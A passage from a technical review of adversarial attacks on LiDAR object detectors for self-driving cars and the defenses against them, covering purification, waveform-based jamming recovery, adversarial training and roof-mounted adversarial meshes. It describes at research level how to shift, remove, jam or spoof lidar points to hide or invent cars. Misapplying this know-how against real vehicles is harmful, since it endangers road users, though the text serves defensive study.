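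The learned methods also depend on a model of what clean data looks like. Such a model is feasible for 40 categories of isolated objects, but a street contains parked cars, hedges, scaffolding and people half hidden behind vans, and a purifier that models any of these incorrectly may remove something real. APC is also limited because it returns exactly one corrected point for each point it receives. To undo the phantom in front of the wall, it would have to move 500 points back by 12.5 metres each, but the network has only learned corrections on the scale of a single object.

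### Tests on eight detectors

*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* reports the broadest test of simple cleaning steps on real detectors. Zhang and colleagues (not the ATLAS team) attacked eight detectors on KITTI. They tried mirroring the cloud, enlarging it by 2.5 per cent, rotating it by 22.5 degrees, rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre, adding 1 centimetre of random noise, and keeping a random 95 per cent of the points. They also tried a clustering filter, which divides the frame into 20 clusters and drops points more than three standard deviations from their cluster's centre.

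The table shows the mAP ratio averaged over the eight detectors. The "defense known" column averages the scores that they list for each detector.

| Cleaning step | 10 cm shifts, defense unknown | 10 cm shifts, defense known | 2% of points removed | 164 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 47.3% | 62.3% | 81.9% |
| Mirror | 57.4% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 86.3% |
| Enlarge | 54.1% | 47.5% | 63.3% | 87.6% |
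| Rotate | 59.9% | 47.8% | 63.0% | 86.4% |
| Round to 1 cm | 48.0% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Add noise | 48.5% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 84.6% |
| Keep 95% | 51.7% | 47.5% | 62.0% | 85.1% |
| Clustering filter | 47.8% | 44.2% | 60.8% | 83.6% |

Much of rotation's strong result in the first column comes from a single detector, PointPillar (the paper's name for PointPillars). Its ratio was 7.28 per cent without a defense and 59.52 per cent with rotation, probably because rotating the cloud sorts the points into different pillars and so breaks up a pattern that the attacker had tuned to the original ones. But when the attacker computed the shifts on the rotated cloud, the ratio was only 7.66 per cent, so almost all of the gain had depended on the attacker not knowing the one fixed angle.

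Adding fresh random noise did no better. The attacker averaged the gradient over several random draws and followed the average, and the mean ratio was slightly lower than with no defense. A defender could instead draw a new rotation angle for every frame, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, but the attacker's obvious response would be to average over angles in the same way.

Even the "defense known" column probably overstates the robustness of some detectors. Gradient attacks work poorly on many voxel detectors, because all the points in a voxel receive the same gradient and moving a point can put it into another voxel. A direct attack on SECOND, a voxel detector, left a ratio of 70.80 per cent, while shifts computed on PointRCNN and reused against SECOND left 49.77 per cent. A cleaning step in front of such a detector may therefore look more effective than it is.

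The clustering filter barely helped against shifts, and it lowered the average ratio under removal. Part of the reason is that, unlike the nearest-neighbour rule, it judges each point by its distance from the centre of a large cluster. Twenty clusters in a 100,000-point frame hold about 5,000 points each, enough to span several objects and a stretch of road, so a point far from the centre may well belong to a real car at the cluster's edge.

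The last column provides little evidence about phantoms. The attacker in that test places 164 new points on top of influential existing ones and moves them by up to 30 centimetres, which distorts real objects. The experiment doesn't test a freestanding car made of 500 false points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformations offer little protection once the attacker knows about them, and turn to adversarial training.

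### Cleaning whole frames

Since that study, several groups have built purifiers for full driving scenes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models-Based Purification for Common Corruptions on Robust 3D Object Detection*, observe that the earlier diffusion defenses suit only dense clouds of single objects. Their method, LiDARPure, divides the scene into voxels, adds noise, and then removes it using each voxel's geometric features as a guide. They tested it on 19 kinds of natural corruption and report that it improved detectors' average precision by up to 20 per cent. Fog and sensor noise don't adapt to the defense as an attacker could, so these tests don't show how well it would resist an attack. For now, the researchers recommend LiDARPure for applications with low frame rates, such as robotics.

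The same group went on to address adversarial attacks on detectors in *LiDAR-SPD* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which combines diffusion with a spherical projection of the point cloud. Diffusion methods for robust detection are still slow. Qu, Mei and colleagues point out in *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* that these methods typically need many denoising steps per frame.

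A lighter approach exists for segmentation, the task of labelling every point as car, road, person and so on. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, work on range images, in which each pixel holds the distance measured along one ray. A SemanticKITTI frame becomes an image of 64 by 1,024 pixels. An attack on such an image moves points only along their rays, as a laser does, although by much smaller distances. The purifier looks for a cleaned image Yᵣ, given the attacked image Yₙ, that minimises

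½‖Yₙ − Yᵣ‖² + λR(Yᵣ) + μ‖∇ₕYᵣ‖²

The first term keeps the result close to the measurements, R is a penalty learned from data, and the last term discourages jumps between horizontal neighbours. A normal solver would repeat its update many times, but Gkillas and colleagues turn five updates into the five layers of a small network and train it. The purifier has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the segmentation network it protects.

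They measure segmentation by IoU over labelled points instead of boxes, and say that the purifier restores more than 60 per cent of the IoU lost to the attack. Their figures support this for SemanticKITTI, where the share is 69 to 74 per cent, but not for their second dataset, SemanticPOSS, where it is 57 to 59 per cent. Purification worked less well for cars, the class that matters most here. At the middle attack strength on SemanticPOSS, the IoU for cars fell from 0.787 to 0.417. Purification raised it to only 0.547, whereas retraining the network on attacked data raised it to 0.671.

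They also ran the purifier on a test vehicle with a 16-channel lidar and an automotive computer, over a 20-minute urban route. They had no hand-made labels for this drive, so they scored each output against the network's own output on clean data, which gives an unattacked frame a score of 1. At the middle of three attack strengths, the attack reduced the score to 0.361 and purification raised it to 0.437, recovering about 12 per cent of the loss. As with the object classifiers, the attack targeted only the segmentation network.

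A range image also shows why a phantom survives smoothing. Like a real car, the phantom has consistent range values across its pixels and sharp edges where the wall behind it begins, so there is nothing for smoothing to correct.

### When the points are gone

Attacks that remove points are even harder to counter, because a filter can only work with the points it receives. Zhang and colleagues tested cleaning steps against an attack that deleted the most influential 2 per cent of points. None of the steps changed the average ratio by more than 1.5 percentage points, and two of them deleted further points.

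Rebuilding can repair moderate damage to a single object. When an attacker deleted the most important points from ModelNet40 objects, PointNet scored 36.1 per cent undefended, 44.6 with DUP-Net, 58.3 with IF-Defense and 79.4 with APC, which had trained on this attack. Those damaged objects still keep most of their shape, but a removal attack on the road can delete all 500 points of a car, leaving a purifier nothing to extend. At best, the cloud contains a suspicious gap where the car blocked the view of the road. Dark, unreflective surfaces can leave gaps too, so a purifier that filled such gaps with cars would create phantom cars.

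Jamming leaves noise where a car's points should be. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) applied two outlier filters to jammed point clouds. The filters removed some of the noise but recovered no objects.

Their own defense, PULSAR-Net, uses the full waveform that the receiver records for each direction, which is the strength of the incoming light over time. The sensor then picks one peak from the waveform, turns it into a point, and discards the rest. Under jamming, it usually picks one of the attacker's pulses, but the weaker reflection from the real car is often still in the recording.

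Sensors that fire several lasers at once provide the best clue for separating attack pulses from real reflections. The attacker's beam is wider than the whole sensor, so every active receiver records the same false pulses. Real reflections arrive at different times because each laser hits a different spot. PULSAR-Net labels each part of the waveform as background, real reflection or attack pulse. It then masks the attack pulses and takes the highest remaining peak.

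Yoshida and colleagues trained PULSAR-Net entirely on simulated waveforms derived from KITTI and nuScenes frames, with jamming across the front 90 degrees. They counted a point as recovered if it lay within half a metre of its true position along the ray. Without a defense, about 3 per cent of the points were recovered. With five lasers firing together, PULSAR-Net recovered 86 per cent on nuScenes and 90 per cent on KITTI. With lasers firing one at a time, it recovered 68 per cent on nuScenes and 73 per cent on KITTI. Subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms recovered only 38 and 30 per cent and left many false peaks.

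Jamming reduced every detector in the simulation to an mAP of zero. At best, reconstruction brought PointPillars back to 65.5 on nuScenes, compared with 69.9 on clean data. PV-RCNN on KITTI recovered less fully, reaching 56.7 compared with 74.8 on clean data.

They then worked with a manufacturer to build a lidar that outputs its waveforms, and jammed it with a real laser. Reconstruction combined with the CenterPoint detector found 92 per cent of the vehicles that the attack had hidden in static scenes, and 73 per cent in driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h. They could not replay the drives without the attack, so the driving figures have no clean baseline. The network processes almost 32 frames a second, which is fast enough, but it was running on a high-end desktop graphics card.

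This is the only defense here that recovers removed objects from real evidence, but it needs hardware that most vehicles lack. Sensors normally discard the waveform to save storage and bandwidth, so the manufacturer has to provide access. The physical attacks also followed a known jamming method, although in simulation Yoshida and colleagues varied the timing of each false pulse by up to 20 nanoseconds, or 3 metres of range, to keep the network from relying on a regular rhythm. An attacker who knew the defense could, for example, try weakening the pulses until they resemble reflections, or flooding the receiver until the true peak no longer stands out.

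## Training a detector on perturbed point clouds

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights and needs no filter in front of it. The trained network runs as fast as before, but training takes longer and accuracy on clean data often falls. Zhang and colleagues retrained the same eight detectors this way on KITTI after their cleaning steps had failed against adaptive attacks. Some of the results are implausibly good.

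### The detection loss as a min-max problem

For a detector, the min-max formula of adversarial training becomes

min over θ of E [ max over X′ in B(X) of L_det(f_θ(X′), G) ]

Adversarial training of a lidar detector has the same form as for any other network, with the clean cloud X as the input and the set of labelled boxes G as the correct answer. The detection loss L_det is the sum of two errors. The first is in the confidence scores, which should be high where there is an object and low everywhere else. The second is in the position, size and heading of the boxes that should match an object.

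L_det is a single number, so the inner maximisation produces whichever errors raise it fastest, whether a phantom, a hidden car or many slightly displaced boxes. Thirty displaced boxes around parked cars may add as much to the loss as one missed pedestrian in the lane. A detector with a low average loss under this attack may therefore still be weak against an attacker who wants to create one specific phantom.

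The labels G stay the same when the point cloud is perturbed. This is correct when points shift by a few centimetres, but when points are deleted, it is correct only if some of each object's points remain. If a car loses all its points, its label remains, and many such frames would train the detector to report cars where it has no evidence of them.

### One round of training

For an attack that shifts points, a round of training goes as follows.

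1. Take a frame X and its labelled boxes G from the training set.
2. Run the detector, compute L_det, and calculate the gradient gᵢ = ∂L_det/∂pᵢ for every point. This is a three-dimensional arrow in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Move each point a distance α along its arrow.
4. Measure how far the point now is from its original position pᵢ. If the new position p̂ᵢ is more than ε away, replace it with pᵢ + ε(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)/‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖.
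5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as the training budget allows.
6. Run the detector on the attacked frame and update the weights θ to reduce its loss there.

Step 4 shortens a shift without changing its direction. With a limit of 5 centimetres, a shift of (6, 0, 8) centimetres has length 10, so it becomes (3, 0, 4). The attack has to compute new shifts each time the frame is used, because the weights have changed since the last time and the old shifts may no longer do much harm.

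Zhang and colleagues adapt the same loop to the other two operations. To delete points, the attack removes those with the largest gradient lengths, ‖gᵢ‖. Their full attack removes 2 per cent of the points in a frame over ten rounds, or about 200 points per round in a 100,000-point frame. It recomputes the gradients each round because the remaining points on a car matter more once some have gone.

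The attack adds points by copying the 164 highest-scoring ones and shifting the copies. A penalty on the Chamfer distance keeps the new cloud close to the original. This distance is the average gap between each point in one cloud and the nearest point in the other, summed over both directions.

### How many steps and how far

A single step would be enough if the loss were linear. Yan and Yin derive the one-step attack from that approximation. For small shifts δᵢ, the loss is roughly

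L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + Σ gᵢ · δᵢ

If no shift may be longer than ε, the sum is largest when every point moves a distance ε along its own gradient, so δᵢ = εgᵢ/‖gᵢ‖. Yan and Yin give the version for images, which limits each coordinate separately and uses only the signs of the gradient. On a point cloud, that version would allow shifts of up to √3ε, or 8.7 centimetres when ε is 5 centimetres.

Because a real detector's loss is curved, an attack that takes many small steps and adjusts its direction between them can do more damage than a single step. The difference is large for some detectors. With perturbations limited to 10 centimetres, one step reduced the mAP of a normally trained PointPillars from 67.22 to 40.51, and forty steps reduced it to 4.90. For SECOND, mAP was 57.82 after one step and 49.30 after forty.

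Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as long as normal training. One step roughly doubles the time, and forty would multiply it by about 41. Zhang and colleagues used one step in training, for efficiency, and forty in testing.

How to interpret the results depends on the step length used in training, which the paper does not state separately. It gives a step length of ε/30 for its iterative attacks. If training used the same value, the single step moved each point by only 1.7 millimetres. The strongest attack begins from a random shift within the limit, so the training frames would then have been closer to frames with random noise than to attacked ones. If the step covered the whole limit, the detector did train on one-step attacks.

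Zhang and colleagues limited point shifts to 5 centimetres in training and 10 in testing, and went no higher because larger shifts visibly deform a car. A wide limit covers more attacks but makes the correct boxes harder to learn, particularly for small objects. A narrow limit may have little effect on some detectors. At 5 centimetres, a forty-step attack lowered the score of a normally trained SECOND only from 69.64 to 64.03, but lowered that of PointPillars from 67.22 to 22.09.

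For added points, the training limit was also 5 centimetres, so the training frames, like those in the cleaning tests, contained no freestanding phantoms. (Training on whole false objects is a separate approach.)

### Why voxels disturb the gradients

The loop relies on gradients that point towards a higher loss, and in voxel detectors they often don't. For a voxel V with N points, the average position that many of these detectors start from is

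f_V = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

The chain rule then gives every point in the voxel the same gradient, (1/N) ∂L_det/∂f_V. An attacker with ten points in a voxel can change thirty coordinates, but the gradient provides only three numbers, so all ten points move together and their arrangement within the voxel stays the same.

The gradient is also computed as if each point stays in its voxel, because no gradient passes through the step that assigns points to voxels. SECOND's voxels are 5 centimetres wide on KITTI, so a 5-centimetre shift along a horizontal axis moves every point into a neighbouring voxel. The same shift would move about a third of the points out of a pillar 16 centimetres wide. These moves change which voxels are occupied, and the detector uses that occupancy as evidence of shape.

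Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on SECOND. When they shifted the points by up to 10 centimetres but kept the original grouping, the detector retained 98.63 per cent of its clean mAP. When they regrouped the points, as a real detector would, the attack sometimes improved detection. At a limit of 7 centimetres, the mAP ratio rose to 103.19 per cent. So they tried moving the points against the gradient, which should lower the loss. The table gives the mAP ratio after forty steps at 10 centimetres, for versions of SECOND with different voxel widths.

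| Direction of the shift | 5 cm voxels | 10 cm voxels | 16 cm voxels | 20 cm voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | 93.77% | 101.10% | 93.61% | 89.55% |
| Against the gradient | 70.80% | 74.23% | 97.37% | 101.78% |

With small voxels, moving points against the loss gradient makes detection worse, when it should improve it. With large voxels, fewer points change voxel, the gradient becomes more accurate, and moving against it slightly improves detection. Zhang and colleagues kept the default voxel sizes and reversed the attack's direction in their later experiments. This makes the attack stronger, but an attack that works best in reverse is probably far from the inner maximum.

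PointPillars has a different weakness. It describes each point by its coordinates and intensity, and also by its offsets from the centre of the pillar and from the average of the points in it. With all of these inputs, it kept 7.28 per cent of its mAP at 10 centimetres. Removing the offsets raised this to 64.25 per cent without adversarial training. Changing the pillar width made no such difference. An engineer who wants PointPillars to withstand small shifts should probably try removing the offsets first, although Zhang and colleagues report only the ratios for these variants, so any loss of clean accuracy is unclear.

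Later experiments add to the doubts about gradient attacks on voxel detectors. A similar gradient attack in *LiDAR-SHIELD* gave the same ranking. At 10 centimetres on KITTI, SECOND kept 65.48 per cent of its mAP and PointPillars kept 10.59 per cent. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used attacks designed for lidar detectors and found the reverse ranking. Their shifting attack tries to lower a confidence value that combines the class score with the overlap of the boxes. On Waymo it cut the average precision for cars by 91.0 per cent for CenterPoint, a voxel detector, but by 9.4 per cent for PointPillars. The two papers also differ in their datasets, voxel detectors and budgets, so the attack may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, it would be unwise to call voxel detectors robust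 just because gradient attacks fail on them.

### Balancing clean and attacked frames

A detector trained mainly on attacked frames may lose accuracy on clean ones. Adding the clean and attacked losses for every frame can help, but the larger loss can then dominate training. Zhang and colleagues introduced Balanced Adversarial Focal Training (BAFT), which resets the weights of the two losses each time, based on whether the detector currently performs worse on the clean or the attacked frame.

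It first turns the losses into two shares that add up to 1:

p_clean = e^(−L_clean) / (e^(−L_clean) + e^(−L_adv)), and p_adv = 1 − p_clean

A high share means an easy frame. BAFT then borrows from focal loss, a standard formula that makes detectors concentrate on hard examples. For each of the two frames it computes

w̃ = −(1 − p)^γ ln p + ζ

The focusing parameter γ controls how quickly the weight falls as a frame gets easier, and the offset ζ keeps it above zero. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 2 and ζ to 0.5. Finally, the method divides each w̃ by their sum to get w_clean and w_adv, and trains on

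L_total = w_clean L_clean + w_adv L_adv

Suppose the clean loss is 1.0 and the attacked loss is 2.0.

| Quantity | Clean frame | Attacked frame |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Share p | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| (1 − p)² | 0.072 | 0.534 |
| −ln p | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| w̃ | 0.523 | 1.202 |
| Final weight | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The total is 0.30 × 1.0 + 0.70 × 2.0 = 1.70, compared with 1.5 for a plain average. Only the difference between the losses affects the weights, so losses of 4.0 and 5.0 would give the same 0.30 and 0.70. If the detector starts to lose accuracy on clean frames, L_clean and its weight both rise.

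Much of the balance between the clean and attacked frames comes from the offset. Without it, the clean frame in this example would have a weight of only 0.03, and the detector would train almost entirely on the attacked frame. The offset keeps the clean weight at 0.08 even when the attacked loss is larger by 5.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on PDV, a voxel detector, with test shifts of up to 10 centimetres. On clean data, normal training gave a mAP of 75.91, BAFT 74.34, adding the two losses 73.59, and conventional adversarial training 71.65. BAFT also scored higher under attack than adding the two losses, 76.61 to 72.48, so its changing weights appear to help. Conventional adversarial training had the highest score under attack, 87.61, well above all of PDV's clean scores.

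### Results on KITTI

The table gives the mAP of all eight detectors before and after training against shifted points. "AT" stands for conventional adversarial training. SECOND, Voxel-RCNN, PDV and Part-A² are voxel detectors, PV-RCNN combines voxels with raw points, and 3DSSD and PointRCNN use only raw points.

| Detector | Clean: normal | Clean: AT | Clean: BAFT | Attacked: normal | Attacked: AT | Attacked: BAFT |
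|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 65.62 | 70.35 | 49.30 | 84.99 | 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 73.19 | 76.61 | 59.67 | 69.71 | 78.42 |
| PDV | 75.91 | 71.65 | 74.34 | 46.77 | 87.61 | 76.61 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 72.68 | 74.12 | 56.22 | 83.29 | 82.11 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 64.69 | 65.16 | 4.90 | 47.16 | 44.94 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 73.31 | 75.23 | 35.37 | 60.53 | 67.48 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 69.90 | 71.33 | 13.63 | 34.67 | 31.81 |
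| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 70.94 | 72.27 | 10.49 | 38.36 | 35.24 |

Averaged over the eight detectors, conventional adversarial training lowered clean mAP from 72.1 to 70.2 and raised mAP under attack from 34.5 to 63.3. BAFT raised the clean average to 72.4 but scored 1.6 points lower under attack. The figures for the last four detectors are more believable. PointPillars went from almost useless under attack to 47.16 and lost about 2.5 points on clean data, while the raw-point detectors recovered to roughly half of their clean scores.

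Adversarial training brought only small gains against dropped points. With 2 per cent of the points removed, the average mAP under attack was 45.0 after normal training and about 51 after either kind of adversarial training. Much of that gain came from PDV, which rose from 36.54 to 58.14 with conventional adversarial training. The other seven detectors gained about 4 points on average, though one of them, 3DSSD, lost 1.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute PDV's weakness to its use of the number of points in each candidate box as an input. Adversarial training probably made it rely less on that number.

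BAFT with dropped points raised the clean mAP of all eight detectors, by 2.2 points on average. It also raised SECOND's mAP under natural faults, by 3.12 points when 32 beams were missing, 3.58 when each object had lost half its points at random, and 0.88 in simulated snow. Zhang and colleagues suggest using BAFT as ordinary data augmentation, and these gains support that use better than they support a claim about security. But the researchers don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so a gain of one or two points on a single detector may not mean much.

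Conventional adversarial training against added points roughly halved the clean mAP of the two raw-point detectors, from 72.62 to 36.93 for PointRCNN and from 71.48 to 36.00 for 3DSSD. BAFT reduced the loss, leaving them at 63.14 and 54.67. Neither detector became more robust. Under attack, PointRCNN scored 56.80 after normal training, 30.35 after conventional adversarial training and 54.54 after BAFT. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop in clean mAP. The detectors may have stopped detecting one or two of the three classes that mAP averages over (cars, pedestrians and cyclists), or the training may have failed to converge.

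With conventional training, the other six scored between 2 and 18 points higher against attacks that add points, but the test was probably too easy. The scores listed for the normally trained detectors under attack match those from a separate series of tests with a shift limit of 1 metre. In that series, the same attack lowered SECOND's score to 53.59 with a limit of half a metre, but only to 60.40 with a limit of 1 metre. The larger limit permits every attack that the smaller one does, so a good search would do at least as much harm at 1 metre.

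All of the retraining took place on KITTI. Without any defense, PDV kept 84.37 per cent of its mAP on Waymo under 10-centimetre shifts, compared with 61.61 per cent on KITTI, so retraining may help less on Waymo.

### When attacked frames score higher than clean ones

After conventional adversarial training, SECOND scored 65.62 on clean frames and 84.99 on attacked ones. Even the best clean score of any detector in the study, under any kind of training, was only 77.43. PDV and Part-A² also scored higher on attacked frames than on clean ones, as did Voxel-RCNN with BAFT. Zhang and colleagues present these figures as robustness, but robustness can't raise a detector's score on attacked frames above its score on clean ones.

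The budget allows each point to move by up to 10 centimetres, so an attacker could also leave the frame unchanged, which gives SECOND an mAP of 65.62. Its worst-case mAP is at most 65.62 and could be far lower. An attack that leaves the detector at 84.99 has therefore failed.

An attack can fail because of gradient masking, where training shapes the loss so that its gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions even though harmful shifts still exist nearby. A gradient-based attack then misses these shifts, although another search method might find them. Voxel detectors show signs of gradient masking even before adversarial training, since attacks computed on other networks often degrade them more than attacks computed on their own gradients.

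Masking could explain an attacked score close to the clean one, but it doesn't easily explain one 19 points higher. Useless shifts amount to random noise, which doesn't normally help a detector find cars it had missed. To find them, the detector needs extra information in the frame about where the objects are. The attack has this information because it computes the gradients from the labelled boxes G.

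Label leaking, a term from research on image classifiers, occurs when the perturbation depends on the correct label and the model learns to infer the label from the perturbation. For example, an attack might always push the points on a labelled car outwards by 5 centimetres and treat the points of a hedge differently. A detector trained on such frames can learn to recognise the push. It could then easily find a distant car with eight points that it would miss in a clean frame, but no real attacker would mark the cars in this way.

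Label leaking is most likely in one-step training, because a single step turns the label into a simple, repeatable pattern that the detector can learn. However, the test used forty-step perturbations, which may not contain that pattern.

The reversed direction of the attack offers a more specific explanation. All seven cases in which attacked mAP exceeded clean mAP after training on shifted points involved voxel detectors. Zhang and colleagues had reversed the attack because, with small voxels, moving points against the gradient hurt a normally trained SECOND. Training on shifted points should make a detector less sensitive to points that change voxel. The gradient would then become accurate again, as it is with 20-centimetre voxels, and a reversed attack would push every point towards a lower loss, in effect using the true boxes to help the detector. With 20-centimetre voxels the reversed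 attack raised mAP by only about 2 per cent, so the direction alone is unlikely to account for 19 points. A detector that had also trained on such helpful shifts might gain much more.

PDV's scores are consistent with some form of leaking. Its attacked mAP was 16 points above its clean mAP after conventional training, 2 points above after BAFT, and 1 point below when training added the two losses. Leaking could produce this pattern because a detector that must also find cars in clean frames can't depend on a signal those frames lack. Voxel-RCNN doesn't follow the pattern, since only BAFT raised its attacked mAP above its clean mAP. If the training step really was 1.7 millimetres, the detectors were exposed to very little of any leaked pattern, and the direction of the test attack would explain more of the high attacked scores.

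A few further runs would settle most of this:

- To test for leaking, compute the shifts from the boxes that the detector itself reports on the clean frame. The attack stays strong, because most of those boxes are right, but it can no longer point out the cars that the detector missed. If SECOND drops from 84.99 to 65 or below, the true labels were supplying the difference.
- Another check for leaking is to add a false box on an empty stretch of road to G before computing the shifts. A detector that reads the perturbation will tend to report a car there.
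- To test the direction, run the attack both ways on the retrained detector and keep the worse result for each frame.
- To test for masking, search for harmful shifts without using the detector's gradients. If that search does more damage than the gradient attack, the gradients were hiding something.

If a detector were really robust, no search would find perturbations much more damaging than those from the gradient attack, and mAP would start at or below its clean value and fall steadily as the perturbation limit grew. Zhang and colleagues report none of these tests for the retrained detectors.

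Black-box attacks, which search without gradients, are computationally feasible, but their failure is weak evidence that a detector is robust. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a black-box attack with 20 added points reduced a normally trained SECOND from 70.43 to 52.51 mAP. This loss of about 25 per cent is not far short of the 28 to 35 per cent that the gradient attack achieved with 300 points. Chandorkar and colleagues used a version of the same black-box attack on four other detectors, and it typically lowered their performance by less than 2.6 per cent.

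### Work from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to match the breadth of the KITTI experiments, so those remain the main evidence, although they used detectors from 2018 to 2022. Detectors have since become much more accurate. Chandorkar and colleagues report an mAP on nuScenes of 35.9 for PointPillars and 70.5 for the more recent FocalFormer3D. They found the newer designs as vulnerable as the old ones and recommend adversarial augmentation during training, but their published comparison covers normally trained detectors.

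*Hi-ALPS* (2025), a study of six lidar detectors, suggests that researchers use different defenses for single objects and whole street scenes. It lists adversarial training as a countermeasure for single objects. For street scenes, it describes methods that check physical properties such as distance and occlusion.

The nearest successor, *INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), is a method for coping with noise. It trained four detectors on a curriculum of increasingly hard exercises. A teacher network first identifies the points that matter most to its predictions. A second network then drops some of those points and adds noise to others, in the directions that most disturb the detector. Early in training it perturbs up to 90 per cent of the points slightly, and later it perturbs about half of them much more strongly.

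Darabi and colleagues tested their method against noise and random point loss rather than an attacker. With half the points missing, SECOND's score for cars on KITTI fell from 78.6 to 65.3. The curriculum alone raised it to 71.5, and the full method raised it to 77.2. Under Gaussian noise, the full method raised the score from 57.3 to 76.5. These are large gains, but the detectors had trained on the same two kinds of damage, and the paper doesn't include the retrained detectors' results on clean frames. Darabi and colleagues also write that SECOND's score for buses under noise rose from 38.6 to 69.8, but in their table it rose from 23.4 to 38.6.

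Random point loss is also much milder than a laser attack concentrated on one car, because even a 50 per cent loss leaves about half of the car's points.

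## Training on attacks that are physically possible

A lidar measures only along the rays it fires. If the 64 beams of Waymo's roof lidar are evenly spaced, they are 11 centimetres apart at 20 metres. An attack that lifts a point by 5 centimetres usually leaves it between two beams, where the sensor could not have recorded it. Attacks that shift each point freely can also move neighbouring points on a car door independently, although the door is rigid. A detector trained on such frames learns to withstand point clouds that no sensor produces. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) therefore attacks detectors with a solid object, which changes the cloud only in ways the sensor could measure.

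### Rendering an attack along the rays

To add an object to a recorded frame, the software places a 3D model in the scene and calculates where each laser ray first hits it. If tᵢ is the distance originally measured along ray i, and sᵢ is the distance at which that ray meets the object, the new measurement is

tᵢ′ = min(tᵢ, sᵢ)

where a ray that hits nothing has an infinite distance. Taking the minimum applies occlusion, because the object's points replace those of whatever stands behind it. The same rule works for false points from a laser, once the software has assigned each of them to a ray.

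The detector then trains on the altered frame with the original labels. A car with a strange load on its roof keeps its box, and a group of false points gets none. (Ground-truth sampling typically pastes objects into a frame without the occlusion step, which may be one cause of phantom detections.)

### An object on the roof

Tu and colleagues looked for a single object that would hide any car carrying it. They started from a sphere, represented as a mesh with 162 vertices, and let it deform within a box 1.4 metres long, 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre high. The search minimised

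L_adv = Σ −IoU(b*, b) · log(1 − s)

where b* is the car's true box and the sum runs over every predicted box b that overlaps it by an IoU of more than 0.1 and has a score s above 0.1. Lowering this sum pushes down the scores of all the boxes on the car, especially those that fit it best. A second term kept the surface smooth. To position the mesh, they fitted a car model to each car's points and treated the top 20 centimetres as the roof.

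The attack's main target was PIXOR, a detector that records only whether each voxel is occupied. Gradients cannot pass through that step, so the researchers optimised the mesh with a genetic algorithm. On a variant of PIXOR that allows both methods, the genetic algorithm did about as well as a gradient attack. On KITTI, the finished mesh hid 77.3 per cent of the cars that PIXOR had previously detected. Meshes optimised for PointPillars and PointRCNN hid 57.5 per cent and 32.3 per cent of cars from those detectors, respectively. The initial sphere, before optimisation, had little effect.

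They then retrained PIXOR in two ways. For random augmentation, they put a randomly generated mesh on one car in each frame. For adversarial training, they also optimised the mesh. A full search for every frame would have taken too much computation, so they alternated one update of the mesh with one update of the detector, and restarted from a new random mesh every 30 steps.

The table shows how often each object hid a car before and after retraining. For the six everyday objects, the attacker could rotate the object, slide it by up to 10 centimetres and move its vertices by up to 3 centimetres.

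| Object on the roof | Normal training | Random meshes | Adversarial meshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form mesh | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Table | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Bike | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| No object (clean AP) | 74.37 | 74.92 | 73.97 |

Training on random meshes achieved about 95 per cent of the reduction that training on adversarial ones did against the free-form mesh, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Cars with cargo on the roof are rare in the training data, so adding any cargo probably helped PIXOR more than making that cargo adversarial.

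These figures are more credible than most in this field because Tu and colleagues optimised a new mesh against the retrained detector, so the attack was adapted to the defense, although only with an object on the roof. However, when rendering the mesh, they added its points to the frame without removing the points behind it, so some rays had two returns. The retrained detector could have learned to recognise those double returns, which a real object would not produce. They also retrained only PIXOR, so it is unclear how much PointPillars or PointRCNN would gain.

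### Detectors that also use a camera

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to MMF, a detector that projects camera features into 3D and merges them with lidar features. The attacker could now change the mesh's colours as well as its shape. The rendering also now accounted for occlusion by keeping only the nearer point on each ray.

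On XENITH, a dataset with 77,818 vehicle samples from North American cities, the attack hid the car or created a false object elsewhere 49.76 per cent of the time. Optimising the mesh against the camera branch alone was almost as effective, at 49.59 per cent, whereas optimising it against the lidar branch alone reached only 15.33 per cent. The earlier shape attack succeeded against a lidar-only detector 32.60 per cent of the time. Adding the camera therefore made the detector less vulnerable to changes in shape but much more vulnerable overall.

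Adversarial training lowered the success rate to 14.97 per cent. To save time, the researchers kept one mesh throughout and updated it five times for each update of the detector. Adding feature denoising, which averages similar features inside the image network, lowered the rate to 10.82 per cent. Clean AP fell from 84.64 to 83.97.

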